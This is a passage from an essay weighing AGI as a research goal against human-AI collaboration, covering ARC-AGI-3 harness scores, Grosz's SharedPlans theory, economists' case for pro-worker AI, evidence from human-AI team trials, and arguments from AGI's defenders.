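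The three replies show that people misuse the term and that AGI makes a poor sole goal for a field, but not that it is a bad goal for anyone who pursues it. I think generality debt is a better argument that it is, because it would apply whatever we called the goal. A team trying to build a system that matches an educated adult at everything has put off asking which of those abilities anyone needs. If a hospital then wants the system to help set doses for older patients, someone still has to find out whether it is safe for that. The defender's best answer is that building one general system and testing it for each use may be cheaper than building a hundred narrow ones. Whether it is cheaper is an empirical question that a definition won't settle.

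### Vague goals elsewhere

Vague goals have not done other sciences much harm. Medicine aims at health, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves list among the concepts that involve value judgements. A medical researcher can test whether a drug lowers blood pressure without defining health. The goal of health is still useful because it gives doctors a reason to drop a target, such as a blood pressure level, if patients who reach it are no better off. AI research began in a similar way, with the Dartmouth proposal's general conjecture and seven narrower topics.

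Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not oppose all unifying goals, and they allow that strong consensus may be crucial for collective action on climate change. Governments can state a limit on warming in degrees, however, while AGI has no such unit of measurement.

A bigger difference between AGI and health as research goals is that a lot can depend on when AGI is achieved, so its definition must let people tell when that has happened as well as give research a direction. In December 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had agreed the previous year on a definition for their contract, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this a stark departure from OpenAI's public definition, and doubt that an emphasis on profit will lead to the most useful products,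 especially for minority groups.

The profit definition fails as a definition of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone generates billions without being intelligent, and a brilliant system that its makers gave away would not qualify. Lawyers may like the definition because accountants can check a profit, while nobody can check "most economically valuable work". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said he doesn't think AGI as the contract defines it will ever be achieved, according to Gizmodo.

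### One model, one day, two scores

Medicine's example suggests that a vague goal is harmless if researchers have good specific targets along the way. For AGI, the obvious candidates are tests, and one of the best known is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and reach it. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, because ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

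On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two best scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The games were the same, but the harness was different. A harness is the software around a model, which controls things like what it remembers from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to choose which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran both with different amounts of reasoning:

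| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did much better with OpenAI's harness and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The harness had also affected the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and condense its records. Under ARC Prize's harness, the model had to work out the game again after every action.

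OpenAI has a point, since we wouldn't test people by making them forget their plans after each move. ARC Prize also has a point, because a common interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with that interface. The right score depends on whether "the system" is the model or the model plus its software, and none of the definitions of AGI above settles this. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably be suspicious of the higher score, since they think workarounds for a missing memory hide the weakness, though a customer who just wants the work done has no reason to care about that.

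If a laboratory made "100% on ARC-AGI-3" its target, it could get most of the way to that score by improving the harness around its model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Nvidia built a harness that took another company's model, Claude Opus 5, from a score of 30.2% to clearing every level. Improving the harness is legitimate and makes a better product, but it might not be the kind of progress that the people who chose the target had in mind.

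Reaching the target also didn't settle whether Astra is AGI. OpenAI presented Astra in its launch post as having maxed out the test. ARC Prize agreed that the results were a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said from the start that a perfect score would not be proof, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. Legg and Hutter foresaw this problem in 2007 with an analogy from mathematics. If we defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain set of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. They concluded that we should keep the ideal definition and look for better tests of it. ARC Prize is doing much the same and is already working on what its next benchmark should measure.

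Many reports also misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage did this. With the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warned in 2025 that the ARC tests might become another benchmark for companies to chase, with extra media attention because of the link to AGI.

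Still, ARC-AGI-3 has been useful for finding out what models can do, even though it was a poor target for anyone who wanted to know when to stop. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more actions than people even when it solved a game, but Astra with the Provider Adapter harness used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

### The retreat from the term

Some of the people who did most to popularize the term AGI have become less enthusiastic about it. Scientific American reported that Sam Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. *OpenAI CEO Says ‘AGI’ Term Losing Relevance* (Sun, 2025) reports that he told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term" because rapid advances were making it harder to define. Fortune (2025) described a wider industry shift toward pragmatism that summer.

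Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, gives a similar reason. In Briefly's *Anthropic's president says the idea of AGI may already be outdated*, she says that AI has already surpassed people by some definitions, since Anthropic's model Claude can write code about as well as many professional engineers. But people can still do a lot that Claude can't. She suspects the concept is outdated rather than wrong.

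Jensen Huang of Nvidia has declared AGI achieved but also played down its importance. He would rather ask whether AI is doing useful work and "generating profitable tokens" (units of text that a model produces). TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* objects that scams are profitable too. His proposal has much the same weakness as the $100 billion definition, and it also suits Nvidia's interests, since the company sells the chips that AI runs on.

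Yoshua Bengio has less obvious commercial reasons. Das's *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* reports that he said in February 2026 that it might once have been exciting to think of AGI reaching human level, but that the idea was now "meaningless". He expects systems that are extremely stupid in some ways and dangerous in others. If he is right, anyone who waits for AGI to arrive before worrying could miss the danger, and scientists should test for particular capabilities instead. Four months earlier, Bengio had co-authored the ten-ability definition. The two positions are compatible, since he was objecting to the idea that AGI arrives at a single moment, and the most useful part of the definition is its uneven profile of abilities.

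In the same month, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Nature, 2026) that, "by reasonable standards", we already have artificial systems that are generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They think people deny this because they are confused about what general intelligence is and biased toward the human kind.

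Bengio could agree with Chen's group about everything a given model can and can't do, and still disagree about whether general intelligence is compatible with large gaps. Further tests of the model would not resolve that disagreement, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive have the same problem. The claim that AGI is too poorly defined to guide research is most convincing here, because a researcher deciding what to fix next can learn a lot from a model's gaps but nothing from deciding whether it counts as AGI.

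The retreat from the term "AGI" also offers a rough test of whether the word or the goal was at fault. If the word was at fault, research should improve as people stop using it. But the companies have changed their vocabulary much more than their plans. Altman's 2026 principles, for instance, kept general AI as an aim after he had called the term "AGI" not very useful.

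## Should research aim at systems that work with people instead?

By the time Grosz told Ford that people and AI systems should complement each other, she had been working on that idea for about thirty years. This direction claim is the only one of the four that offers an alternative to AGI. So it has to pass the tests that critics set for AGI, such as whether the goal is clear enough to guide research and whether pursuing it benefits people.

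### A different question from Turing's

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with one about behavior. In the game now called the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The conversation can be about anything, so preparing a machine for a few topics is not enough. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He later said that success at the full game might take 100 years or more.

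No machine had passed the Turing test when Grosz (2012) looked back at it in *What Question Would Turing Pose Today?*, for the centenary of Turing's birth. A machine has since passed the five-minute version. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that when GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular sort of person, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. They were therefore right only 27% of the time, well below Turing's 70% threshold. This result doesn't show whether people would want to work with GPT-4.5.

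Grosz admired Turing's paper, but she thought he would ask a different question if he were alive. In 1950 one person at a time used a computer, usually for a mathematical problem, whereas people now work in networks of humans and machines. Psychologists have also learned how closely language is tied to cooperation, which the imitation game leaves out because players talk only to win. The test is also pass-or-fail, so a researcher whose program fails learns little about what to fix.

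Grosz proposed that, instead of Turing's question, we ask whether we can imagine a computer working on a team with people for a long time, in uncertain and changing conditions, without its teammates noticing that it isn't human. The following year she put the question to specialists in *A Multi-Agent Systems "Turing Challenge"*, where she judged that the programs of the time would fail except in very simple situations.

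By "without noticing", Grosz meant only that the machine's nonhumanness should not be glaring to its teammates. The machine need not deceive them, or look or act like a person. Her example of a failure is Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, which answered "Toronto" to a question in the category "U.S. Cities". An answer like that leaves teammates wondering whether the system is thinking at all.

Grosz gave several reasons for preferring her question. Researchers can start with simple group activities and work up to harder ones. A system can come close to passing and then improve, and researchers can measure its progress. The question also takes into account that people and computers are good at different things. Her examples are dated, since computers in 2012 were bad at interpreting photographs, but her conclusion that designers should choose the division of labor deliberately does not depend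 on them. And because the test runs over the long term, it can reveal things a five-minute chat cannot, such as whether the system remembers what the team agreed last month.

Two of these ideas are in tension. If a machine has different strengths from a person, such as being able to read ten thousand papers in an hour, its teammates will notice that it isn't human. So the test makes sense only if it counts baffling failures but not baffling successes. Even then, teammates may trust a machine too much if it seems human enough, which was Grosz's own worry about phone assistants. A better test might be whether teammates can predict when the machine will fail.

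Grosz's question is also vague in much the same way as AGI, because it doesn't specify the team, the task or the length of time. A researcher can specify these by choosing a particular hospital ward, but a defender of AGI can choose particular tasks too. The advantage of Grosz's question is that even a partial success is useful to someone on the ward.

### Why a joint plan is more than two plans

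Grosz's theory of what a teammate needs grew out of her work with Candy Sidner on dialogue. Researchers who wrote earlier programs to infer a speaker's plan had mostly assumed that one party wanted something and the other figured out what it was and supplied it. In *Plans for Discourse*, Grosz and Sidner (1988) called this the master-slave assumption and thought it was the wrong basis for a theory of conversation, because people often make the plan together.

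Their main example involves two children, one with a pile of blue blocks and the other with a pile of green ones, who decide to build a tower together. The children have one plan that includes actions by each of them. Describing it as two individual plans would mean that the first child plans a blue tower with empty spaces exactly where the green blocks will go, and the second plans a green tower with spaces for the blue blocks. Neither child has such a plan, since blue blocks can't float and nobody knows where the gaps are until both children have decided where to put things. An individual plan would also give the first child no reason to do anything if the second ran out of green blocks.

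To define such a plan, Grosz and Sidner started with an account by the computer scientist Martha Pollack, who treated one agent's plan as a set of beliefs and intentions. They extended it to two agents with a common goal, and called the result a SharedPlan. It relies on mutual belief, which means roughly that both agents believe something, both believe that the other believes it, and so on. Two agents have a SharedPlan when:

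1. they mutually believe that each of them can do the actions assigned to them;
2. they mutually believe that these actions, taken together, will achieve the goal;
3. they mutually believe that each of them intends to do their own actions;
4. they mutually believe that each of them intends to achieve the goal by doing those actions;
5. each of them really does intend to do their own actions;
6. each of them really does intend to achieve the goal by doing them.

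The last two conditions are both needed to rule out a bluff, in which two people are convinced that they both intend to help but one of them doesn't.

The second condition requires different things for different tasks. When two people lift a piano, they have to believe that each one's lifting will work if and only if the other lifts at the same time. Grosz and Sidner go through a short conversation in which one person says she wants to lift the piano, the other agrees and offers to take the keyboard end, and she offers to take the other end. Each remark adds a belief or an intention that the plan still lacked. On this account, "I hurt my back" is a sensible answer to someone who wants to lift a piano, even though it doesn't mention pianos, because it turns down the joint plan.

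Mutual belief is a demanding condition, and critics had already objected that people who communicate don't need identical beliefs and probably don't have them. Grosz and Sidner replied that people cannot act together with any assurance without mutual belief. They added that people need not say everything, because once both know they are making a plan together, each can fill in the obvious parts and expect the other to do the same. That is reasonable for two adults but riskier with a machine, which may not make the same inferences.

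The original definition covered only two agents, and only tasks that break down directly into actions by one agent or the other. Grosz and Kraus (1993), in *Collaborative Plans for Group Activities*, extended it to larger groups and to tasks whose parts are themselves group tasks, and allowed for contracting out part of the work. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, noted that the original definition had avoided requiring one agent to intend another agent's action. Most of us would agree that if you and I lift a piano together, I can't, strictly speaking, intend to lift your end.

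I can still intend that you succeed, though, and in the later theory, this kind of intention explains why teammates help each other. Someone you have hired only to sand your walls has no obligation to pick up your paint. If the two of you have agreed to paint the room together, she is committed to the rest of the job too, even if she does the same sanding. When she knows you need paint, she should at least consider stopping at the store, though she might decide against it, perhaps because she is on a bicycle. She should also avoid taking the ladder when you need it, and tell you if she can't finish.

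On this theory, a teammate must share the team's beliefs about the goal and the method, be committed to its own part, and be ready to help the others with theirs. A program that carries out instructions perfectly may have only the commitment to its own part.

It also has to choose when to speak. In one of Grosz's projects, a system interrupted its partner only when the expected benefit outweighed the disruption. Suppose the system receives a report that a road is closed while its partner is driving home. If there is a 10% chance that she will take that road and lose 30 minutes, telling her saves an average of 3 minutes. The system should tell her only if the interruption would bother her less than losing 3 minutes. To judge this, it needs a fairly good model of where she is likely to go and how much she minds being disturbed.

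### Coordinating the care of a sick child

The theory suits the medical work that Grosz mentioned to Ford, because no single doctor knows everything about a child with a complex condition. In 2013 Grosz described her group's work on programs that would support health care providers and patients as a team, to improve how they coordinate and communicate medical information.

Doctors would not read the updates if each of them received every one. The lung specialist should hear about a new heart medicine that affects breathing, but probably not about a change to the physical therapy schedule. In principle, a system could use the rule for interrupting a driver to choose which updates to send each doctor. But it would need to know the team's plan, and nobody writes a complete plan for a child's care years in advance.

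In 2016, Ofra Amir, Grosz and Krzysztof Gajos published an algorithm to address this problem. It learns from the team's past interactions who works on what and which activities affect each other, then uses this to choose the information each person is likely to need. In their evaluations, it could learn these patterns and identify relevant information. No published trial appears to have tested whether such a system improves children's health or saves their doctors time.

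That is a modest result for a main example of the alternative to AGI. It shows that the goal produces specific research problems, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wanted, but not that this research helps patients more than general AI does. A family might get some of the same help today by asking a general language model to summarize fifteen doctors' notes, and most of the companies that build such models are pursuing AGI.

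### The economists' version

Grosz argues for systems that work with people mainly on the basis of what makes a good system. Some economists also favor such systems because of their effects on wages and power.

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) distinguishes automation, in which machines take over what people already do, from augmentation, in which machines let people do things they couldn't do before. Both raise productivity. But workers can insist on a share of the proceeds if a company can't produce anything without them, and they lose that power if a machine can replace them. A society could automate everything and share out the income, but most people would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines. Because wealth also brings political power, the majority might never be able to improve their position. Brynjolfsson calls this equilibrium the Turing Trap because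 he thinks the aim of imitating people leads toward it.

He also thinks automation is less ambitious than it looks. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had built machines that did all the work of ancient Greece, they would have herded the sheep, made the pots, repaired the carts and chanted over the sick. The Greeks would have had a lot of leisure, but they still would not have had antibiotics. Most economic value since then has come from new goods and services, and about 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

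The example is a good argument against building machines that copy existing jobs, but a weaker one against AGI. Daedalus's machines could do only the tasks of their time, while a machine that matched people at most intellectual tasks could presumably do medical research. Brynjolfsson partly allows for this when he says that AGI, taken literally, would combine every kind of intelligence and so would not be human-like. His argument about bargaining power still applies to AGI. If a machine discovers the antibiotics on its own, everybody may be healthier, but the people who used to do the research will have lost their bargaining power.

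Brynjolfsson gives three reasons people build AI that replaces workers instead of helping them. Technologists like to copy human abilities because they know the tasks are possible, and a professor can assign one to a graduate student without having to invent a new problem. Managers find it easier to replace a worker with a machine in an existing process than to redesign the business. And in the United States, taxes favor capital over labor. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. If two companies each make $1 billion in profit, but one has a thousand employees and the other has none, the company without employees generates much less tax overall.

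He wants to remove these incentives and replace the Turing test with benchmarks for systems that exceed what people can do alone. He does not want to slow AI down.

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, and their colleague David Autor have since developed a similar view. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five kinds:

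- labor-augmenting technologies make workers more effective at their existing tasks;
- capital-augmenting technologies make machines better or cheaper at theirs;
- automating technologies move tasks from workers to machines;
- expertise-leveling technologies let new groups of workers do what used to require an expert;
- task-creating technologies give people new things to do.

They consider only the last kind unambiguously pro-worker. For example, computer networks and automated heating systems have made wiring buildings more complicated, so electricians can be paid for new skills.

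Two imaginary tools for keeping planes flying reliably and cheaply show how design can affect the value of a mechanic's training. One makes that training worthless by guiding an untrained person with a screwdriver through every step, and its developers hope to replace even that person with a robot. The other makes the training more valuable by recommending what a trained mechanic should test and repair, completing the paperwork, and generating practice cases. The same underlying model could probably run either tool, so the example is more relevant to what companies build with AI than to whether researchers should make it general.

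Acemoglu and colleagues blame the goal of AGI for part of the problem. They write that an ideology with AGI as its highest pursuit grips computer science and the AI community, but that as economists they have "little to say" about changing it. At an event for the paper, Acemoglu called AGI the "apogee" of the vision of AI as an automation technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for ‘Pro Worker-AI’ Plan In New Paper*. He and his colleagues also blame incentives, since leading companies expect to earn more by automating expertise than by creating new tasks. The paper's nine policy directions include investment in health care and education, tax reform, antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise.

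In *WTF is pro-Worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the definition of pro-worker AI is paradoxical, because expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people the same expertise makes it less valuable. By that standard, teaching everyone to read was bad for the few who already could, yet nobody calls universal education anti-worker. He also thinks a technology's effects on workers are too hard to predict. For example, Acemoglu and colleagues count an AI aid for teachers as pro-worker, but it might let less skilled people teach, which would make it expertise-leveling.

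The paradox is not as bad as Gans suggests, because a skill can become more valuable without becoming scarcer if people want more of what it produces. Brynjolfsson's example is the jet engine, which let each pilot carry far more passengers per hour and increased demand for flights so much that the number of pilots grew. The point about prediction is harder to answer. Brynjolfsson agrees that officials can't identify in advance which inventions will augment people, so he prefers broad tax incentives to rules about particular technologies. Researchers can't identify them in advance either, because an airline may use a tool built to help mechanics to hire fewer of them.

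### Do people and AI do better together?

Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate the objection that if AI can act like an expert, companies will replace the expert. They answer that AI will be more effective as a collaborator in most cases. An automated system has to be nearly perfect, because nobody would accept a spreadsheet with made-up numbers. A collaborator only has to help, the way a stethoscope helps a doctor even though it can't make a diagnosis.

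Comparing an AI system to a stethoscope overlooks the fact that only the AI system gives advice. The doctor has to decide whether to believe that advice, and a wrong decision can leave the patient worse off than if either the doctor or the system had acted alone.

The largest review of the evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT. They combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that reported how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Which comparison matters depends on the decision being made. A hospital that will keep its doctors in any case needs to know whether the tool improves on doctors alone, but a hospital considering letting the software decide should compare the combination with whichever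 of the two is better alone.

The average hides large differences. Combinations did relatively well on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, and lost ground on tasks that involved choosing between options. But only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. It also mattered who was better to begin with, as two of the experiments show:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
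|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who were good at identifying birds could presumably tell when to ignore the AI. People looking for fake reviews did barely better than chance, and they were probably no better at judging when the AI was wrong, so they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

If adding a person helps mainly on tasks where the person is better than the AI, the number of such tasks should fall as AI improves. This weakens the case that collaboration will usually win. The systems in these experiments are now old. Newer models may explain themselves better, but they are also more likely to be better than the person at the task.

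Later trials are more varied. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford published one in 2026 in which about 1,300 members of the British public read medical scenarios and had to say what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the language models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Participants often left out important details, and they didn't always pick up the right suggestion when a model made it. In Grosz's terms, the person and the model never established what they both believed about the patient. The models dated from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions, but we couldn't learn that from its score on a medical exam.

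In a 2025 experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI also helped people propose ideas outside their own specialty. The researchers called the AI a "cybernetic teammate", and it is fair to say it augmented people. But a manager could also see the result as a reason to employ half as many people.

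A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is closer to the division of labor that Grosz had in mind. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. In the trial, which included more than 100,000 women, AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read the riskiest. This cut the number of readings by 44%. Results published in 2026 showed that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the group whose scans were read the usual way. This met the trial's goal of showing that the new method was no worse. The trial didn't test AI without radiologists, so we can't tell how much the radiologists contributed.

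None of these trials tests Grosz's proposal, since none followed people working for months with a system designed to keep track of a joint plan. The disappointing results could even support her proposal, because they suggest that a capable system doesn't automatically become a good partner. But they also mean that the benefits of partnership are still partly unproven, like those of AGI.

### Would a good enough teammate be AGI?

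One objection is that research on systems that work with people may lead to AGI anyway. According to Grosz, a system that met her challenge would need to model its teammates' knowledge, abilities and preferences, decide what to share with whom, manage plans and recover from errors. She also wanted to keep Turing's rule that conversation can be about anything. A machine that could do all this on any team would be hard to distinguish from AGI.

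Grosz's best reply is that nobody needs a teammate who can work on every team. A nurse can be excellent on a children's ward without being able to run a factory. Grosz's challenge allows partial success, so researchers could help many people without coming close to building a system that could work on any team.

Still, even specialized work draws on general knowledge. If a mother mentions that she has started working nights, a good nurse realizes that the child's evening medicine may be a problem. A program that knows only about medicines will miss this. Language models got much better at this kind of inference by training on text on all kinds of subjects, which supports the case for pursuing generality. The two goals also share at least one obstacle. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on the ten-ability test of AGI, and a system that forgets every meeting would also be a poor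 teammate.

A machine could score 100% on all ten abilities and still collaborate badly, for example by changing the plan without telling anyone, because the test measures what a system can do by itself. Grosz has argued since the 1990s that designers have to build collaboration in from the start and cannot add it later. The Oxford trial is some evidence for this, since the models had the medical knowledge but their users still got the answers wrong. However, a better model might learn to ask the right questions without anyone designing it to collaborate.

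Meeting Grosz's challenge would not satisfy the economists, because a machine that can do everything a human team member does can also replace that person. Brynjolfsson's proposed benchmark has a similar gap, since a machine working by itself could exceed anything that people can do alone. A stricter benchmark would require the team to beat both the people and the machine working separately, the comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues used. A laboratory could adopt this target now, one task at a time. It would have to drop any task that the machine does better without help, and there may be more of those every year if AI keeps improving.

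## Why do other researchers consider AGI a legitimate goal?

Grosz wants people and machines to divide a task according to what each does well. John McCarthy, who named the field of AI, thought such arrangements could be a way of giving up on it. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he complained that slow progress and the demand for applications had led many researchers to redefine AI so that people do parts of the task that a human-level program would have to do itself. McCarthy (1998) added in *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* that taking these redefinitions seriously impedes progress, "especially by students".

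McCarthy defended AGI as what the field exists to build. Other defenders argue that AGI would help with every other problem, that general methods eventually outperform specialized ones, or that someone will build AGI anyway and careful people should be involved. Few defenders use all four arguments, and some of the arguments conflict.

### The field's original purpose

McCarthy (1988), in *What's Left to Do in Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the main goal of AI research is to make computer programs as intelligent as people. He credited the goal to Turing, who thought researchers could essentially reach it by 2000. By 1988, McCarthy considered that date unlikely, but he saw no reason to think the goal impossible.

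John McCarthy used a physics exam question to explain what researchers miss when they aim for less than human-level AI. The question asks how to find the height of a building with a barometer, and the expected answer is to measure the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer off the roof and time its fall, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. Nobody can list in advance all the everyday knowledge someone might need to grade such answers. In nearly all AI research, McCarthy wrote, a person decides beforehand which facts the program will take into account. A human-level program would have to decide for itself what is relevant. If a person working with the machine always makes that decision, its designers never have to work out how a program could make it.

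McCarthy also made a claim about resources, but it was the reverse of the one critics make about AGI. *First AAAI presidential message* (McCarthy, 1983) argued that too few people were doing basic research in AI relative to the number working on applications. McCarthy partly blamed the US government. From 1970, the Defense Department, whose research agency was AI's largest supporter, had to justify all its research by a direct military use. He also suspected that the chance to make money had lured people away. But he thought the main reason was that basic research was very hard, because nobody knew the right theory and few experiments were informative. He wanted AI to have an equivalent of the fruit fly, which geneticists study because its genes are easy to experiment on, rather than for any practical use of the flies.

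In *Routes to the Summit*, the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson compares the history of AI to an attempt on an unclimbed mountain. Some climbers abandoned the summit, saying it was nobler to use their gear to help people along the route. Others found their gear so useful that they left for the "green valleys" of biology, business and defense. Nilsson wrote this about fifty years after the climb began, and reported that most of the remaining climbers thought reaching the summit might take another fifty years or longer.

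McCarthy considered it a waste of time to define an inherently approximate concept precisely. Nobody can say exactly which rocks make up Mount Everest, but Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay certainly climbed it. This is a good reply to the objection that a goal must be precisely defined. It is less helpful for AGI today, because researchers can't agree whether they are near AGI the way climbers can agree whether they are near the top of Everest.

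Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, predicted that the field was about to return to general programs, which would use specialized programs as tools, much as people do. Today's language models work this way when they call a calculator or a search engine, but the return took longer than he expected. In his slides for a 2008 lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson listed the fields that were using AI's tools, then wrote that little work was being done toward human-level AI and asked why.

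In "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" (2005), Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". A program passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of jobs that machines can do, according to Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes this test as even more demanding than Goertzel's, which requires a robot to enroll at a university and earn a degree. Nilsson wanted researchers to build a system with minimal built-in abilities that could learn any of these jobs, as a person can, rather than automate the jobs one at a time. Adams, Arel and colleagues took this as a pragmatic goal for AGI research in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012).

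The employment test shows why the economists who favor pro-worker AI object to AGI. Under this test, a machine is more successful the more paid work it can take over. The jobs in Nilsson's 2008 slides include dishwasher, proofreader, and marriage and family counselor.

Peter Voss, who runs an AI company and says he coined the term AGI with Goertzel and Legg, thinks that even people who mean to build AGI drift away from it. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, call this the "Narrow AI Trap". It works as follows:

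1. Researchers need results soon, because academics have to publish and companies have to impress investors.
2. The fastest way to get a result is for the programmers to work out how to solve the particular problem.
3. The program then solves it, but most of the intelligence involved was the programmers'.
4. The benchmark score goes up, and the program is no better at learning something new.

The software that people build around a model to raise its score on ARC-AGI-3 may be an example, if most of the improvement comes from the engineers' understanding of the games. Voss and Jovanović say that very few of the tens of thousands of AI researchers work directly on AGI, and they don't count research on generative AI as AGI work. In their view, the hundreds of billions of dollars that critics complain about aren't going to AGI research. They recommend building systems that learn concepts continuously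 and in real time, and point to their own design.

Grosz thinks AGI distracts from work that helps people, while McCarthy and Voss think demands for useful work distract from AGI. Both sides assume we already know which goal matters more. The researchers who turned to helping people did so because they decided AGI mattered less, not because they forgot about it. The founders' intentions are no reason to overrule that decision.

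McCarthy had a better argument, which doesn't depend on what the founders wanted. He wrote that even someone who cares only about applications should want more basic research, because the applications people hoped for needed new ideas. This is convincing, but it supports basic research in general, including work with goals other than AGI, such as Grosz and Sidner's theory of joint plans, which aims to explain how two people can build a tower together.

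McCarthy's own choice of basic research also turned out badly. In 1983 he thought the key problem was to formalize common sense, or write everyday knowledge in a logical language that a program can reason with. Machines have since become much better at using everyday knowledge, mostly by learning to predict text. Someone who followed his advice would have pursued the right goal for decades with a method that contributed little to present systems.

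### Help with every other problem

When Ford asked how DeepMind had found investors, given that an AGI company has so little to sell in the short term, Demis Hassabis said that the technology was general-purpose, so if DeepMind could make it powerful enough, there should be "hundreds of amazing applications for it". A talented group would have to do a lot of research first, and he thought fewer than 100 people in the world could have contributed to it in 2009 and 2010. He called AGI the company's one "moonshot goal". He said its programs played games only for training, because he wanted general algorithms that would also work on real problems.

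DeepMind used to summarize its plan as solving intelligence, and then using it to solve everything else. The reasoning goes:

1. Problems such as disease and climate change persist partly because nobody has worked out how to solve them.
2. A generally intelligent machine could work on any of them.
3. Therefore, someone who helps to build AGI helps with all of them, while someone who builds a narrow system helps with one.

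Voss and Jovanović ask us to imagine a computer with the knowledge of a cancer expert, and a million copies of it working day and night. Hassabis, still similarly hopeful, told the Guardian in August 2025 that the change could be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe ten times faster.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has estimated how much this might be worth. In "If We Succeed", an essay of 2022, he supposes that general-purpose AI could give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living, which would take roughly a tenfold increase in the world's output. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he put this at a rise from $76 trillion a year to $750 trillion. An extra $674 trillion every year, discounted at 5% a year, has a present value of about $13.5 quadrillion. (To get this figure, divide the yearly gain by 0.05.)

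That figure assumes AGI exists now. If it arrived 30 years from now, the same discount rate would reduce the value to about $3.1 quadrillion, and if it had only a 1% chance of arriving, the expected value would still be $31 trillion. So "very far in the future" isn't enough to defeat this argument. But the figure depends heavily on Russell's assumption about living standards, and it measures the total value of AGI. A researcher choosing between AGI and hospital software needs to know how much difference one more researcher makes to each, which the total value doesn't show.

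A more serious difficulty is that problems persist for reasons other than a shortage of intelligence. A million cancer experts would have excellent ideas for drugs, but they would still have to give the drugs to patients and wait to see who lived longer. Copies of the same expert might also all make the same mistake. Many people already go without known treatments because nobody will pay for them. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Demirer and colleagues found that AI greatly increased the amount of code developers wrote without increasing how much people used their apps.

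Hassabis could reply that a good enough intelligence would also find faster ways to test drugs, perhaps by simulating a cell. That may be right for some problems. But the more we rely on AGI to remove each obstacle, the more our reasoning resembles Schmidt's excuse for data center emissions.

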